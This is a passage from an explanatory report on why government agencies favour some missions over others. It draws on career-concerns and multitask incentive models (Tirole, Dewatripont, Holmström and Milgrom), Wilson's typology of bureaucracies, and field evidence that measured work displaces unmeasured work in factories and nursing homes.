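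In the second, observers expect a positive effort ê. They divide performance by ê to estimate ability. With average ability of 1, the engineer expects an estimate of e/ê, so another unit of effort is worth d/ê. The engineer sets g′(e) = d/ê, and in equilibrium e must equal ê, which gives

g′(e)·e = d

With the same cost function and discount factor, e² = 0.9, so effort is about 0.95. The same official, with the same job, salary and measure, can therefore be diligent or idle, depending on what other people expect.

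The engineer prefers to be idle, because tomorrow's average wage is worth 0.9 today with or without diligence, and diligence lowers the engineer's payoff by 0.45. Tirole concludes that officials who don't know their own ability would rather not have a mission to live up to. Those who know they are able may want one so that they can prove it, and the less able then have to accept one too, to avoid revealing their lower ability.

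If that is right, officials would readily refuse new tasks when they can't tell whether they would be good at them. Tirole conjectures that this is why many agencies turn down new assignments. Such refusals are hard to reconcile with the theory that bureaucrats always want a bigger agency. But fear of more oversight, a clash of cultures or competition for resources could explain them just as well as Tirole's conjecture does.

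### Single, composite and fuzzy missions

Now give the engineer both tasks and one unit of effort to divide between them. Performance on each task is ability times the effort spent on it, plus luck. Tirole works through this case with normally distributed ability and luck. To get round numbers, let average ability be 1, and let ability and both kinds of luck have a variance of 1. Observers who expect efforts ê₁ on certification and ê₂ on inspection will then estimate ability as

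(1 + ê₁x₁ + ê₂x₂) / (1 + ê₁² + ê₂²)

Each result counts in proportion to the effort that observers think went into it.

In a *single-mission* equilibrium, observers expect the engineer to put all effort into certification, so they ignore inspection and their estimate is (1 + x₁)/2. The engineer then ignores inspection too, because it brings no reward, and this confirms what observers expected. An equilibrium in which everyone attends only to inspection exists for the same reason. If the public needs some of each, both equilibria are bad, and neither will correct itself.

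In the *composite* equilibrium, observers expect an even split and give each result a weight of one third. An hour on either task helps the engineer's reputation equally, so the engineer is willing to split the time evenly. An uneven split can't be an equilibrium. If observers expected 60 percent certification and 40 percent inspection, they would give certification more weight, and the engineer would spend all their time on it.

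But the engineer is only just willing to split time between the two tasks, because both do equal good to a reputation. Suppose engineers have slight personal preferences that outsiders can't see, so that some like hangars a little more than offices and others the reverse. Even a tiny preference then leads those who prefer hangars to spend all their time on inspection and those who prefer offices to spend all of it on certification. Observers who understand that almost nobody splits can't go on assuming an even split, so the composite equilibrium disappears.

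A third possibility is the *fuzzy* mission. Each official pursues one task, half choose certification and half inspection, and outsiders don't know who chose which. Suppose an engineer works on certification and scores 2 on it and 0 on inspection. Observers will be about 88 percent sure that certification was the goal, and will estimate the engineer's ability at 1.38, instead of the 1.5 they would have estimated had they known the goal. After a bad year, with 0 on certification and a lucky 1 on inspection, they will estimate 0.84 instead of 0.5. The engineer's reputation therefore depends less on performance, which gives the engineer less reason to try. Tirole reports that incentives were weaker under fuzzy missions than under single ones in every example that he and Mathias Dewatripont had developed by then.

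The composite mission collapses so easily because the example assumes that an hour of either task is equally tiring. If each task became steeply more tiring as the engineer did more of it, the engineer would have a personal reason to divide the time between them, and a slight preference would only shift the division.

The result also depends on what observers accept as proof of talent. Tirole considers a case where officials of low ability always fail at both tasks, so one success proves high ability. Suppose an able engineer's chance of success at a task equals the share of time spent on it. Concentrating on one task guarantees a success, while an even split gives a 75 percent chance of at least one. But if observers require success at both tasks, concentrating gives no chance of meeting that standard and an even split gives 25 percent. A legislature that wants balance therefore needs observers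 who aren't impressed by success at only one task.

To explain which of several possible equilibria arises, Tirole borrows Thomas Schelling's idea that people coordinate on whatever stands out, such as the wording of a law or the speeches of a forceful leader. A small immediate reward, such as fewer hostile hearings, may also determine the outcome. The report turns next to the agencies Wilson studied, which show more of how this happens.

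### The 1999 model of government agencies

In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole built this idea into a multitask model of officials' careers. They found that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives, more so when the missions are fuzzy.

In the example above, an engineer whose only mission is certification gains half a unit of reputation from a unit of effort. With an even split between two missions, the gain is a third. The gain also falls from a half to a third in the additive version, where ability affects every result. Observers who see two results know more about the engineer overall, but they give each one less weight, and an hour of work improves only one of them.

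This also helps explain why Dewatripont and colleagues find that specialization raises incentives. If one engineer only certifies and another only inspects, observers judge each on a single result, and the gain returns to one half.

Their model also implies that *professionalization*, or staffing an agency from an established profession, creates a sense of mission, because professionals know whom they want to impress. Tirole gives the example of the Federal Trade Commission, where lawyers want to show legal skill to law firms and economists want to impress other economists in universities and consulting firms. Professional staff therefore make an agency's mission less fuzzy, but they bring their profession's mission, which may not be the one Congress wanted.

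Finally, agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's result that a principal should forbid more activities when rewards are weak. If the hope of a better job does little to keep officials working on what Congress wants, Congress has more reason to give detailed instructions. This also makes agencies harder to compare. An agency with many missions may perform badly because its officials lack focus or because Congress restricts what they can do, and the model predicts that both will occur together.

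Some agencies may still do better with more than one mission. Stronger incentives mean more effort, but a regulator that puts great effort into certification and none into inspection may be worse than one that does a moderate amount of both. In the formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), ambiguity about priorities does harm, but one organization with competing missions can still be better than two because the underlying tasks may need coordination. Kaarbøe and Olsen find that sole responsibility for a task can make career incentives too strong, in which case officials should share responsibility for both tasks.

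*Multitask Agency Problems* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 2000), a short companion paper, ends with the question of which tasks to put in the same job. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) describes two of the competing answers. Holmström and Milgrom's approach groups tasks that can be measured about equally well, so that a strong reward for one doesn't draw effort away from another. Dewatripont and Tirole's approach keeps conflicting tasks in separate jobs. Both would separate certification from inspection. They differ on tasks that conflict and are equally hard to measure, such as advising manufacturers on new designs and investigating those manufacturers' safety culture. One person could do both under Holmström and Milgrom's approach but not under Dewatripont and Tirole's.

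### Does the easily measured task still win?

The slogan is roughly right for bonuses when its two conditions hold, but for careers its accuracy also depends on whether ability and effort add or multiply.

Inspection becomes harder to measure if the variance of luck in its results rises from 1 to 4. In the additive version, observers who see both results then give certification a weight of 0.44 and inspection a weight of 0.11. The slogan holds in this case because an hour of certification does four times as much for the engineer's reputation as an hour of inspection.

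In the multiplicative version, both single-mission equilibria survive. If observers expect the engineer to work only on inspection, they give the inspection record a weight of 0.2 and the certification record a weight of zero, because they think a good certification record without effort must be luck. The engineer then spends all day on inspection, even though it is the harder task to measure. Each unit of effort earns 0.2, compared with 0.5 if observers expected the engineer to work only on certification, so an engineer who could also choose how hard to work would work less.

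Tirole gives a simpler example in which measurement plays no role. Students can study mathematics, Latin or both, and the subjects are equally difficult and useful. If universities select on mathematics grades, students neglect Latin. Latin grades then reveal little about talent, so universities are right to ignore them.

A task must also require ability if it is to build a worker's reputation. Anyone can sign an inspection log, so signing many of them does little to help an inspector get a job elsewhere.

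Kaarbøe and Olsen make a related distinction between results that a court could *verify*, on which a contract can depend, and results that people in the field can only *observe*. A hospital can pay a doctor for the number of patients treated, so a bonus favors quantity. It can't write a contract for the quality of treatment, but other doctors hear about quality through professional networks, and it affects who gets hired, so the prospect of a better job favors quality.

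Career rewards may still not protect safety work. Bonatti and Hörner (2017) model research-intensive and creative fields, where success is rare and a first breakthrough reveals that someone is talented. Prevention often lacks such moments. An accident investigator who finds the cause of a famous crash can build a reputation, but an inspector who notices a cracked bolt and has it replaced probably won't, because nobody will hear about any accident the repair prevented.

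When the reward is a career, officials therefore focus on the task that observers use to judge their ability. Ease of measurement still matters, because observers need something to look at and trust it less when it is noisy. But they may judge a prosecutor by one big trial and ignore a spreadsheet of a thousand routine cases.

The career version of the theory is also easier to abuse, because someone can explain anything an agency neglects by saying afterwards that the people who mattered weren't watching. To make a prediction, researchers have to find out in advance who decides officials' futures and what impresses those people, for example by looking at which officials get promoted and where officials go when they leave.

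### Combining careers with bonuses

Most officials have some career incentives and some bonus incentives, if we count budgets and formal ratings as a weak form of bonus. Kaarbøe and Olsen study an agent who earns a bonus for the verifiable task and builds a reputation mainly through the other task.

Their result fits the numerical example from the previous section, in which certification and inspection are each worth 1 and every extra unit of certification displaces half a unit of inspection. Let c₁ and c₂ be the career rewards for a unit of each. If the engineer doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for certification is

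a = 1 − c₁ − ½·(1 − c₂)

Without career concerns, the best bonus is 0.5, as before, and the engineer does 1.33 units of certification and 0.33 of inspection. If inspection brings a career reward of 0.6, the best bonus rises to 0.8. Certification stays at 1.33 and inspection increases to 0.93. The principal can offer a stronger bonus because the engineer also inspects to build a reputation.

A career reward for certification has the opposite effect, since it replaces part of the bonus. Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy had earlier considered only this substitution, and concluded that bonuses should grow as people approach retirement and stop caring about their reputations. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, the bonus may instead be strongest at the start of a career, when the incentive to work on the other task is also strongest.

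Noise in a performance measure lowers the best bonus in the standard model but can raise it here. If the measure of certification becomes noisier, observers judge the engineer more by inspection, so the bonus for certification has to rise to restore the balance. Kaarbøe and Olsen suggest that this may explain why researchers have found both positive and negative correlations between risk and incentives. It could also explain the awkward evidence from Prendergast, but the agent in their model is indifferent to risk, so in real jobs this effect would have to outweigh the usual one. They also warn that career rewards can be harmful. If c₂ is much greater than 1, for instance, the engineer will overwork on inspections that are worth less than the effort they take.

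The problem of self-fulfilling expectations doesn't arise in Kaarbøe and Olsen's model because its performance measures are additive. Gan and Li (2025) study that problem in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, for a worker who has one project and either works or shirks.

In an example that follows their setup, half of all workers are able. Without effort, anyone's project succeeds 20 percent of the time. Effort raises that to 80 percent for able workers and 40 percent for the others, so the average chance of success rises by 0.4. If effort costs 0.24, success has to be worth at least 0.6 more than failure before anyone will work.

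Suppose a worker known to be capable would earn 1 in the next job, and one known not to be would earn nothing. The worker will make an effort only if success brings at least 0.6 more than failure. If prospective employers expect effort, they put the chance that the worker is capable at 67 percent after a success and 25 percent after a failure. Success then raises expected pay in the next job by 0.42, so a bonus of about 0.18 is enough. If they expect shirking, the result doesn't change their estimate, and the bonus has to be 0.6. A bonus of 0.2 could therefore lead to effort or shirking, depending on what prospective employers expect, and the current employer can't tell which from the contract.

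The cheapest reliable solution in Gan and Li's model is to give similar workers different bonuses and keep each amount secret. Some workers get enough that they would make an effort whatever outsiders believe. Outsiders then expect more effort and take results more seriously, which gives the other workers a reason to make an effort for smaller bonuses.

Governments would struggle to copy this, since civil service pay scales usually treat similar people alike. But the model is useful for testing Tirole's suggestion that small rewards can lead officials to favor a mission. If outsiders are convinced that nobody takes inspection seriously, a small reward may change nothing. Some inspectors first need a reason to work hard that doesn't depend on their reputation.

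### Choosing what observers see

A principal who can't set the value of a reputation can still influence the evidence behind it. In the pay model, giving the principal worse information never helps, but Dewatripont and colleagues show in Part I that hiding information from the job market can increase effort. One of their examples is a school that reports only whether students passed. For students likely to score near the pass mark, a little more work can change the report from fail to pass.

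*Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) applies a similar idea to an agent who can do productive work or window dressing, which improves the rating but creates no value. A rating body that cares about welfare may want to withhold some information, because disclosure affects the two kinds of effort differently. An aviation regulator, for example, might leave the count of signed logs out of an inspector's published record.

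The US government traditionally prohibited forced distributions, which cap how many employees can receive each rating, but in 2026 it permitted them for the broader civil service. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, studies how an employee's rating should depend on colleagues' performance. When a group of inspectors performs well, each member looks more talented, because they all came through the same recruitment and training. But the group's success also makes one inspector's good results look more like talent than effort, which reduces the reward for trying. The best confidential rating penalizes inspectors for their colleagues' success when individual results are a good guide to talent, and rewards them for it when individual results are very noisy.

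Yildirim also finds that public ratings produce no more effort than confidential ones and often less, so employers prefer confidentiality, while employees prefer publicity. Each person in this model does one separate task, so it doesn't show whether forced rankings would push officials toward the more visible part of a job. Holmström and Milgrom's logic suggests that rankings based on countable results would.

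*Public Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) models how wages and promotion standards can partly make up for the lack of performance contracts in government. If an agency required several years of inspection work before anyone could run a division, ambitious engineers would have to do that work, although the rule would not ensure that they did it well.

### How well do the predictions hold up?

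Part II compares its predictions with "stylized facts" about government bureaucracies, meaning broad patterns that other researchers had already described. This shows that the model can fit what was already known, which is weaker evidence than predicting something new. More than 25 years later, there seems to be no direct test of its main claims that adding a mission reduces officials' total effort and that outsiders' uncertainty about the mission reduces it further.

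The separate parts of the 1999 model have more support. Kaarbøe and Olsen cite several studies in which both career concerns and money influence doctors' behavior, and research on Chinese officials links measured results to their careers. But a proper test of the whole model would need an agency that gained or lost a mission for reasons unrelated to its performance, and a measure of effort on all of its tasks. The second requirement is harder to meet, because if researchers could measure effort on the neglected task, the people who decide officials' careers probably could too, and the task might not be neglected.

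## How do agencies in practice settle which mission comes first?

Tirole took much of the idea of a mission from Wilson, who had studied police departments, prisons, schools and federal agencies for more than twenty years. In Wilson's account, staff usually settle which mission comes first through how they do their daily work, rather than in a single decision. They often do this before the agency's leaders have expressed a view, and they come to regard that work as the agency's purpose.

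### Who defines the job

Wilson (1989) divided an agency's people into three groups. *Operators* do the front-line work, such as inspecting factories or paying claims. *Managers* supervise the operators and absorb outside political pressure. *Executives* spend much of their time defending the agency's territory, finding money and keeping political supporters. Because their jobs differ, the three groups can have different ideas of what comes first.

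The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* applies this scheme to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, staff at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, warned that cold weather could make seals in the rocket motors fail. A NASA launch manager, whose program was already late, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The executives who gave the order to launch never heard about the argument. The seals failed and all seven crew members died.

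Multitask theory could also explain this case, since it is easy to check a launch date but hard to check the risk of a failed seal. Wilson's scheme adds that middle managers ranked schedule above safety without the executives knowing there was a choice to make.

Staff have this much influence because many official goals don't specify what they should do. A Social Security clerk can work out what to do from the goal "pay benefits on time and accurately," but a diplomat can't do the same from "promote the nation's long-range security." Wilson called goals like the clerk's *operational*, meaning that people can compare the goal with events and agree on whether they have met it. When goals are not operational, other factors define the task.

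Immediate circumstances often decide which mission comes first. As Tirole notes, Wilson found that prison officers put their energy into controlling inmates, whatever the prison system's official position on rehabilitation or deterrence. The need to keep order on a cell block is immediate. Beliefs and professional norms also matter, as with the lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission. According to The Regulatory Review, Wilson thought officials with a free choice would respond to "the full array of incentives operating on them", including workload, the expectations of coworkers and colleagues elsewhere, and their own convictions.

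Outside interests also shape the task, and Wilson sorted them by who benefits from a program and who bears its costs. In *client politics*, a program benefits one industry and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else, so the industry may be the only group watching. In *entrepreneurial politics*, the costs fall on an industry and the benefits are spread over the public. Someone has to rouse the public, often after a scandal, and the agency faces a hostile industry from the start. *Interest-group politics* has an organized group on each side, such as employers and unions in workplace safety. In *majoritarian politics*, both costs and benefits are widely spread, so no group has much reason to watch closely.

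An agency with two missions can face two of these situations at once. For example, promoting aviation resembles client politics, while keeping it safe is closer to entrepreneurial politics. Officials responsible for both would hear from airlines and manufacturers every week, and from the public mainly after a crash.

### Four types of agency

Wilson's best-known classification groups agencies by whether managers can observe an agency's outcomes and its outputs. Outputs here include work that operators do out of their managers' sight.

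| | Managers can observe outcomes | Managers can't observe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe outputs** | *Production agency*: Social Security's retirement program. Countable results get too much attention. | *Procedural agency*: the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Staff follow procedures whether or not they work. |
| **Managers can't observe outputs** | *Craft agency*: the Labor Department's wage investigators. Staff may get results by improper means. | *Coping agency*: public schools. Managers respond to complaints and clash with staff. |

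Production agencies such as Social Security are the easiest kind to manage because a manager can watch clerks process claims and check whether the right payments arrived. But Wilson warned that work with measurable outcomes tends to drive out work without them, a bureaucratic version of Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Wilson made this point in his book two years before Holmström and Milgrom published their model.

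In a procedural agency, managers can count inspections but can't easily see the illnesses those inspections prevented, so they insist on correct procedure. OSHA also shows how measurement can set an agency's priorities. In Wilson's account, as summarized by a policy consultant who writes as davekasten, its inspectors concentrated on clear but minor safety violations and gave less attention to health hazards, which were more serious but harder to measure. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict this if inspectors were judged by the violations they wrote up.

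Wage investigators work out of their managers' sight, but a manager can find out whether an employer has paid the money owed. Such a craft agency therefore relies heavily on professional pride and a sense of duty. In a coping agency, managers can observe neither the work nor its results. A school principal can't sit in every classroom, and can't tell how much of a pupil's progress came from the teacher and how much from home.

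The police have the same difficulty. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, argued that a rise or fall in murders doesn't prove that the police have failed or succeeded. The usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, may have no relation to public order. He proposed measures on a much smaller scale. If one building attracts drug dealers, for example, the police could track calls about that address, pay a resident to count suspected dealers on the street at set times, and survey the neighbors by telephone before and after taking action.

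Agencies can therefore move between the cells of the table if someone pays for better information. The small measures can also mislead, since a street count improves when dealers move around the corner. Wilson acknowledged this but thought that usually much less than 100 percent of crime moved elsewhere. He also expected only a minority of police chiefs to want to try.

### A sense of mission and its price

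Wilson said that an agency has a *sense of mission* when its operators and managers share and approve of one view of its central task. A sense of mission helps managers because people who believe in a task need less supervision and less pay to do it well. According to davekasten, Social Security employees welcomed longer opening hours, including nights and weekends, because the extra hours let more people come in to claim retirement benefits.

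The drawback is that tasks outside the mission get "perfunctory attention, if any at all", as Wilson writes in a passage that Tirole quotes. Wilson's examples there include intelligence officers who worry too little about enemy spies in their own service, drug agents who ignore doctors' improper prescriptions, and power engineers who think harder about efficient generators than about conservation.

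The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) long avoided drug cases. According to davekasten, the Bureau did not want money for narcotics work because agents couldn't "solve" drug trafficking the way they could a kidnapping. A kidnapping or bank robbery has a victim who calls for help, witnesses to interview and a culprit whose arrest closes the case. Drug buyers are willing participants, so agents have to find the crime themselves, often through paid informers, and another dealer may soon replace the one they arrest. Wilson also described a fear that drug money would corrupt agents and damage the Bureau's reputation.

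Ease of measurement doesn't explain this well, because drug arrests and seizures are easy to count, and an agency that only wanted good statistics might have welcomed them. But drug work lacked the kind of success that agents recognized, and it carried a risk that bank robbery cases didn't.

Wilson found that State Department diplomats took little interest in embassy security, even though parts of it are easy to check. Anyone can see whether an embassy has a strong wall and guards at the gate, and an attack on one makes headlines around the world. But diplomats build their careers on dealing with foreigners and reporting what they learn. Walls and guards make those meetings harder, and diplomats see protecting the building as somebody else's job. In the multitask model, diplomacy and security are partly substitutes, and the diplomats' culture determines which of them counts as real work.

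### Contextual goals and unwanted tasks

Wilson used the term *contextual goals* for things an agency must achieve or respect besides the purpose it was created for. A police department exists to keep order, but it must also protect the rights of suspects, keep certain records private and buy its cars through fair bidding. Biber lists duties that Congress gives every federal agency, such as cutting paperwork, and most of them are contextual goals.

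These secondary, or contextual, goals often take priority over the main goal because a breach of one is immediate and easy to prove, while progress toward the main goal is slow and open to dispute. A losing bidder who was treated unfairly will complain this week, but nobody will complain that soon about crime being slightly higher than it might have been. A sensible manager therefore attends to the rules first. *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* contrasts business managers, who watch the "bottom line" of profit, with government managers, who watch the "top line" of constraints.

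Its main example is a Massachusetts office that issues driver's licenses. A manager who shortened the lines there would attract drivers from the Boston office, and the lines would grow again. Legislators would then ask why they should spend more on this office when Boston had no lines. To them, the right budget "produces an equal amount of discontent in all offices". Fairness between towns is not a licensing office's purpose, but it limits how well any office can do its job.

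Contextual goals qualify Biber's prediction, because a secondary goal can dominate when its failures are easy to see, even if its benefits are not.

Agencies also try to avoid new missions, and sometimes give up a lot of money to do so. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which according to davekasten made up two-thirds of its budget. The armed services have accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight. When Congress gave the Social Security Administration a program for disabled workers, staff who were used to sending checks to everyone above a certain age had to decide who was too disabled to work. They missed deadlines, morale collapsed, and the agency had long conflicts with Congress.

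Wilson thought executives care about *autonomy*, meaning a task that clearly belongs to their agency, with few rivals and few people entitled to interfere. He therefore advised them, half-seriously, to look for tasks that nobody else is doing, fight other agencies that try to take over their tasks, and avoid work that differs greatly from the core mission. He also advised them to be wary of joint ventures and of tasks that divide their supporters, and to avoid "learned vulnerabilities", jobs that have caused them trouble before.

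Tirole argued that officials refuse tasks because they don't know whether they will be good at them. This explanation fits the disability program, where staff had no record of judging medical claims, but it fits the food stamp program less well because the department was already running it. Wilson's explanation covers both cases but is looser, since almost any refusal can count as protecting autonomy.

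### Where Wilson and the economists differ

They both think that strong performance pay suits few public jobs, and both expect staff at an agency like OSHA to put their effort into work with visible results. Wilson also has his own example of Tirole's problem of unsettled weights. A welfare department sends every check within a day of the application, which pleases one senator but angers another, because such speed almost certainly means paying people who don't qualify.

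The economic models and Wilson's account differ on why officials neglect some tasks. In the models, an official who neglects embassy security has compared the rewards for security work with those for other work. In Wilson's account, the official may never have made that comparison, because training, colleagues and the agency's history have already shaped their view of what a diplomat does. If rewards are the cause, promoting diplomats for good security work should change their behavior fairly soon, whereas habits rooted in culture should survive the new promotion rules, perhaps until a new generation of staff arrives.

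Some of Wilson's own examples fit the economists' explanation. He wrote that admirals who "earned their flag serving on aircraft carriers" would not press hard for more minesweepers. An economist would say that young officers see who becomes an admiral and ask to serve on carriers. Culture and career incentives reinforce each other here because the people who decide promotions succeeded under the old culture.

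Fear of scandal is easier for economists to include in a model of rewards. Wilson's discussion of the Food and Drug Administration treats scandal as one of the things that define the agency's task. Economists can model a scandal over a harmful drug as a large penalty for a rare but highly visible failure. But scandal changes what "easy to measure" means, because reporters and congressional committees decide which failures people see, and they may ignore a target that the agency publishes every quarter.

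Biber combines the two accounts. An agency could in principle find better ways to measure its neglected goals, but its mission, history and professional staff often hinder this. Foresters, for example, may have little interest in developing measures for anything other than timber. If so, a goal can be hard to measure because the agency has neglected it, and comparing how measurable two goals are today will overstate how much measurability shaped the agency's priorities.

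### When staff care about the mission

Economists later put Wilson's sense of mission into a model. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), assume that some workers value the success of a project for its own sake. A project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort *e* is the chance of success. Effort costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the principal and θ to the worker, who also gets a bonus *b* for it. The worker therefore chooses

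e = b + θ

Caring about the mission has the same effect on effort as a bonus, but costs the principal nothing. The principal keeps π − b from each success, and so chooses *b* to maximize (π − b)(b + θ). If the worker has no attractive job elsewhere, the best bonus is

b = (π − θ)/2

or zero if the worker cares more than the principal does. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the principal. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and makes an effort of 0.3. A worker with θ = 0.2 gets a smaller bonus, 0.2, but makes an effort of 0.4. Low bonuses and hard work can therefore go together, which gives another reason for weak rewards in government besides the difficulty of measurement.

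The result changes when workers have good outside offers. The principal must then pay enough to keep them, but can pay dedicated workers less because they enjoy the mission. Effort depends only on the outside offer, so dedicated workers work no harder than others.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers care about different missions. Two doctors, for example, may be equally devoted to their patients but disagree about how to treat them. Workers put in more effort when they share the principal's mission, so an agency benefits from recruiting people who share its own. Recruiting this way also makes the agency resistant to changes of mission. Suppose a new government changes the mission, and the worker in the example no longer cares about it. Even if the bonus rises to 0.3, effort falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If civil service rules hold the bonus at 0.2, effort falls by half, to 0.2.

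The 2005 model has only one task, so it can't be used to study how incentives for one task affect another. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, links the model to multitask problems by noting that staff who care about the right outcome already take it into account, and that a bonus may pull them toward the parts of it that can be measured. This is a reason to trust dedicated staff, provided they care about the whole job.

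If staff care about only half of their agency's mission, their dedication causes the same problem as a bonus. Suppose that nobody rewards certification in the earlier numerical example, but the engineer loves new aircraft and values each unit of certification at 0.5. Certification then rises from 0.67 to 1.33 and inspection falls from 0.67 to 0.33, the same changes a bonus of 0.5 would cause. This illustrates the drawback Wilson saw in a sense of mission, and it arises without any performance measure. It is also harder to correct, because a principal can't cancel an employee's enthusiasm the way it can cancel a bonus.

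Experiments support part of Besley and Ghatak's model. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* finds that employers can pay less when a job has a socially useful mission. But matching people to a mission they preferred didn't change effort or pay compared with assigning missions at random, even among participants chosen for their motivation. Workers who were allowed to choose the mission didn't work harder in return. Matching may matter more in a career than in an experiment, since diplomats have decades to become attached to a way of working.

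### How far can case studies go?

Wilson's evidence consists mostly of stories about particular agencies, and he chose which stories to tell. He describes the FBI's reluctance to take drug cases, for example, but doesn't report how many agencies accepted a new mission without trouble. Cultural explanations can also become circular. If the only evidence that diplomats' culture devalues security is that they neglect it, then the culture doesn't explain the neglect. An observer would need separate evidence of the culture, for example from training courses or from what diplomats say to new recruits.

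Wilson's book makes few predictions, and davekasten points out that several organizations it praised at length, including the FBI and the Army Corps of Engineers, had very different reputations within a decade. Wilson did not claim to have a general theory, and he had "grave doubts" that anything worth calling organization theory would ever exist. According to The Regulatory Review, he thought the most helpful scholarship stayed as close as possible to what real agencies do. He accepted that rational-choice theory explains why career criminals break the law, but thought it missed what was most important about career public servants, most of whom routinely try to carry out the law.

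That defends the use of cases better than it defends any general conclusion from them. Carpenter (2020) offers a stronger defense in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, and argues that Wilson took more care with categories than many of his successors. Wilson compared only agencies and situations that were alike in the relevant ways, while later researchers have sometimes compared things that can't meaningfully be put on one scale. For instance, an FBI arrest and a Social Security benefit payment are both outputs, but it makes little sense to ask which agency produces more.

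Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, tried to test the four types quantitatively. They coded more than 20,000 objectives from federal agencies' performance reports from 2000 to 2012. They counted an objective as observable if the agency's own work could account for success, and as unobservable if success depended on other people or on social and economic conditions. They then tested Wilson's proposition that career officials are better at running production and craft agencies, and political appointees at running procedural and coping ones.

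The results support half of Wilson's proposition. Having more political appointees was associated with worse performance in production and craft agencies, as he expected. But leaving appointees' posts vacant was associated with worse performance only in agencies that fit none of the four types, whereas his proposition suggests the harm should appear in procedural and coping agencies. Resh and Cho also code observability somewhat differently from Wilson. They would count a fall in unemployment as unobservable, even though it is easy to see, because an agency can't claim the credit. Economists would treat that difficulty as a problem of noise. Since the study compares kinds of leaders, it doesn't test whether a strong sense of mission makes staff neglect their other tasks.

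## Does measured work displace unmeasured work in field evidence?

Case studies like Wilson's show officials neglecting some tasks, but they rarely show what the same officials would have done under different rewards. Field studies can come closer to showing this. The most useful ones follow people or offices whose measured work began to earn a reward, and have separate data on the work that earned nothing. Their results vary widely. Factory workers made more mistakes when a bonus depended on quantity. Indian pupils improved even in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus, and English hospitals treated patients sooner with no sign of extra deaths.

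### Displacement and gaming

When an aviation regulator rewards its engineers for issuing certificates and the number rises, the engineers may actually be certifying more and inspecting less, which is *displacement*. They may also be splitting one certificate into two or backdating late ones, which is *gaming*, where the number improves but the work doesn't. Falsifying data is the most blatant form of gaming.

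Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, use "gaming" for both, but they explain why a government has trouble telling the two apart. A government that knows only that an agency has reported meeting its target can't distinguish between four situations. The agency may be performing well, it may have neglected work that nobody measures, it may have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or it may have missed the target and manipulated the data to hide this.

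An audit can expose falsification, such as a backdated certificate, but an accurate count of certificates will pass any audit even if displacement has left old aircraft uninspected for a year. The causes also differ, because displacement requires tasks that compete for effort, whereas changing a number in a file takes a minute and need not take time from other work.

### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

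The clearest evidence of displacement comes from an experiment in Fujian, China. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers who did packing and simple assembly at five firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded how much each worker produced but knew little about quality, because they sampled at most 5 percent of the goods and didn't note who had made which item.

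The researchers first recorded normal output for about a day. Then half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The next day the groups swapped. In one session, the bonus added about 40 percent to base pay on average. Meanwhile, inspectors secretly checked every item and traced each mistake to the worker who made it. In this kind of research, if researchers can see the neglected work, the boss usually can too, and the secrecy avoided that problem.

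Workers produced 16 percent more per hour with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, and their defect rate rose by 72 percent in a statistical model that compares workers with themselves and uses the logarithm of the rate. Defects were rare to begin with, and the simple averages rose by a third, from 12 mistakes per thousand opportunities with the letter to 16 with the bonus. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. They report that the choice of number didn't affect their results, but the direction of the effect still seems more certain than its size. Output net of defects also rose, so the factories may have gained from the bonus despite the extra mistakes.

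Nearly all of the effect came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29 percent and defect rate by 97 percent. Workers who already earned a piece rate increased their output by less than 4 percent, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues (2018) report the same difference in the published version and attribute it to piece-rate workers already working near their limit. If so, the piece rate may have displaced some care long before the experiment, so that little was left for the bonus to displace. The data can't show whether this happened, because the two groups did different jobs.

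The encouraging letter also raised output, by about 9 percent over the first day, and the model showed no significant increase in defects. The workers could therefore go somewhat faster without being more careless, but they sacrificed quality when they were paid extra for speed and not for care.

Most earlier studies of such bonuses found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this is because someone was usually checking. In one study, windshield installers on piece rates had to replace any faulty windshield at their own expense. An earlier experiment in one of the same Fujian factories found no loss on tasks whose quality managers could see. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid academic reviewers to meet a deadline, they sent their reviews sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports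 to the authors became slightly shorter.

### Nursing homes under observation

Measuring some work can displace other work even if nobody pays a bonus for the measured work, as happened in US nursing homes. The government's Nursing Home Quality Initiative required homes to publish scores on some aspects of their care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the initiative began, the published scores improved and the unpublished ones got worse.

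The reward came from customers, who began to take the published scores into account when choosing a home. Lu found no evidence that homes cut the resources they put into quality. This fits displacement better than cost-cutting, because homes appear to have used much the same resources to produce better results where outsiders could see them and worse results elsewhere.

Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that nonprofit homes responded as strongly as for-profit homes, improving in the disclosed areas and getting worse in the less disclosed ones. This happened even though nonprofit managers have no shareholders to please and may care about residents for their own sake. A sense of mission did not prevent displacement here, at least not in the average nonprofit, which matters for public agencies because they also have no shareholders.

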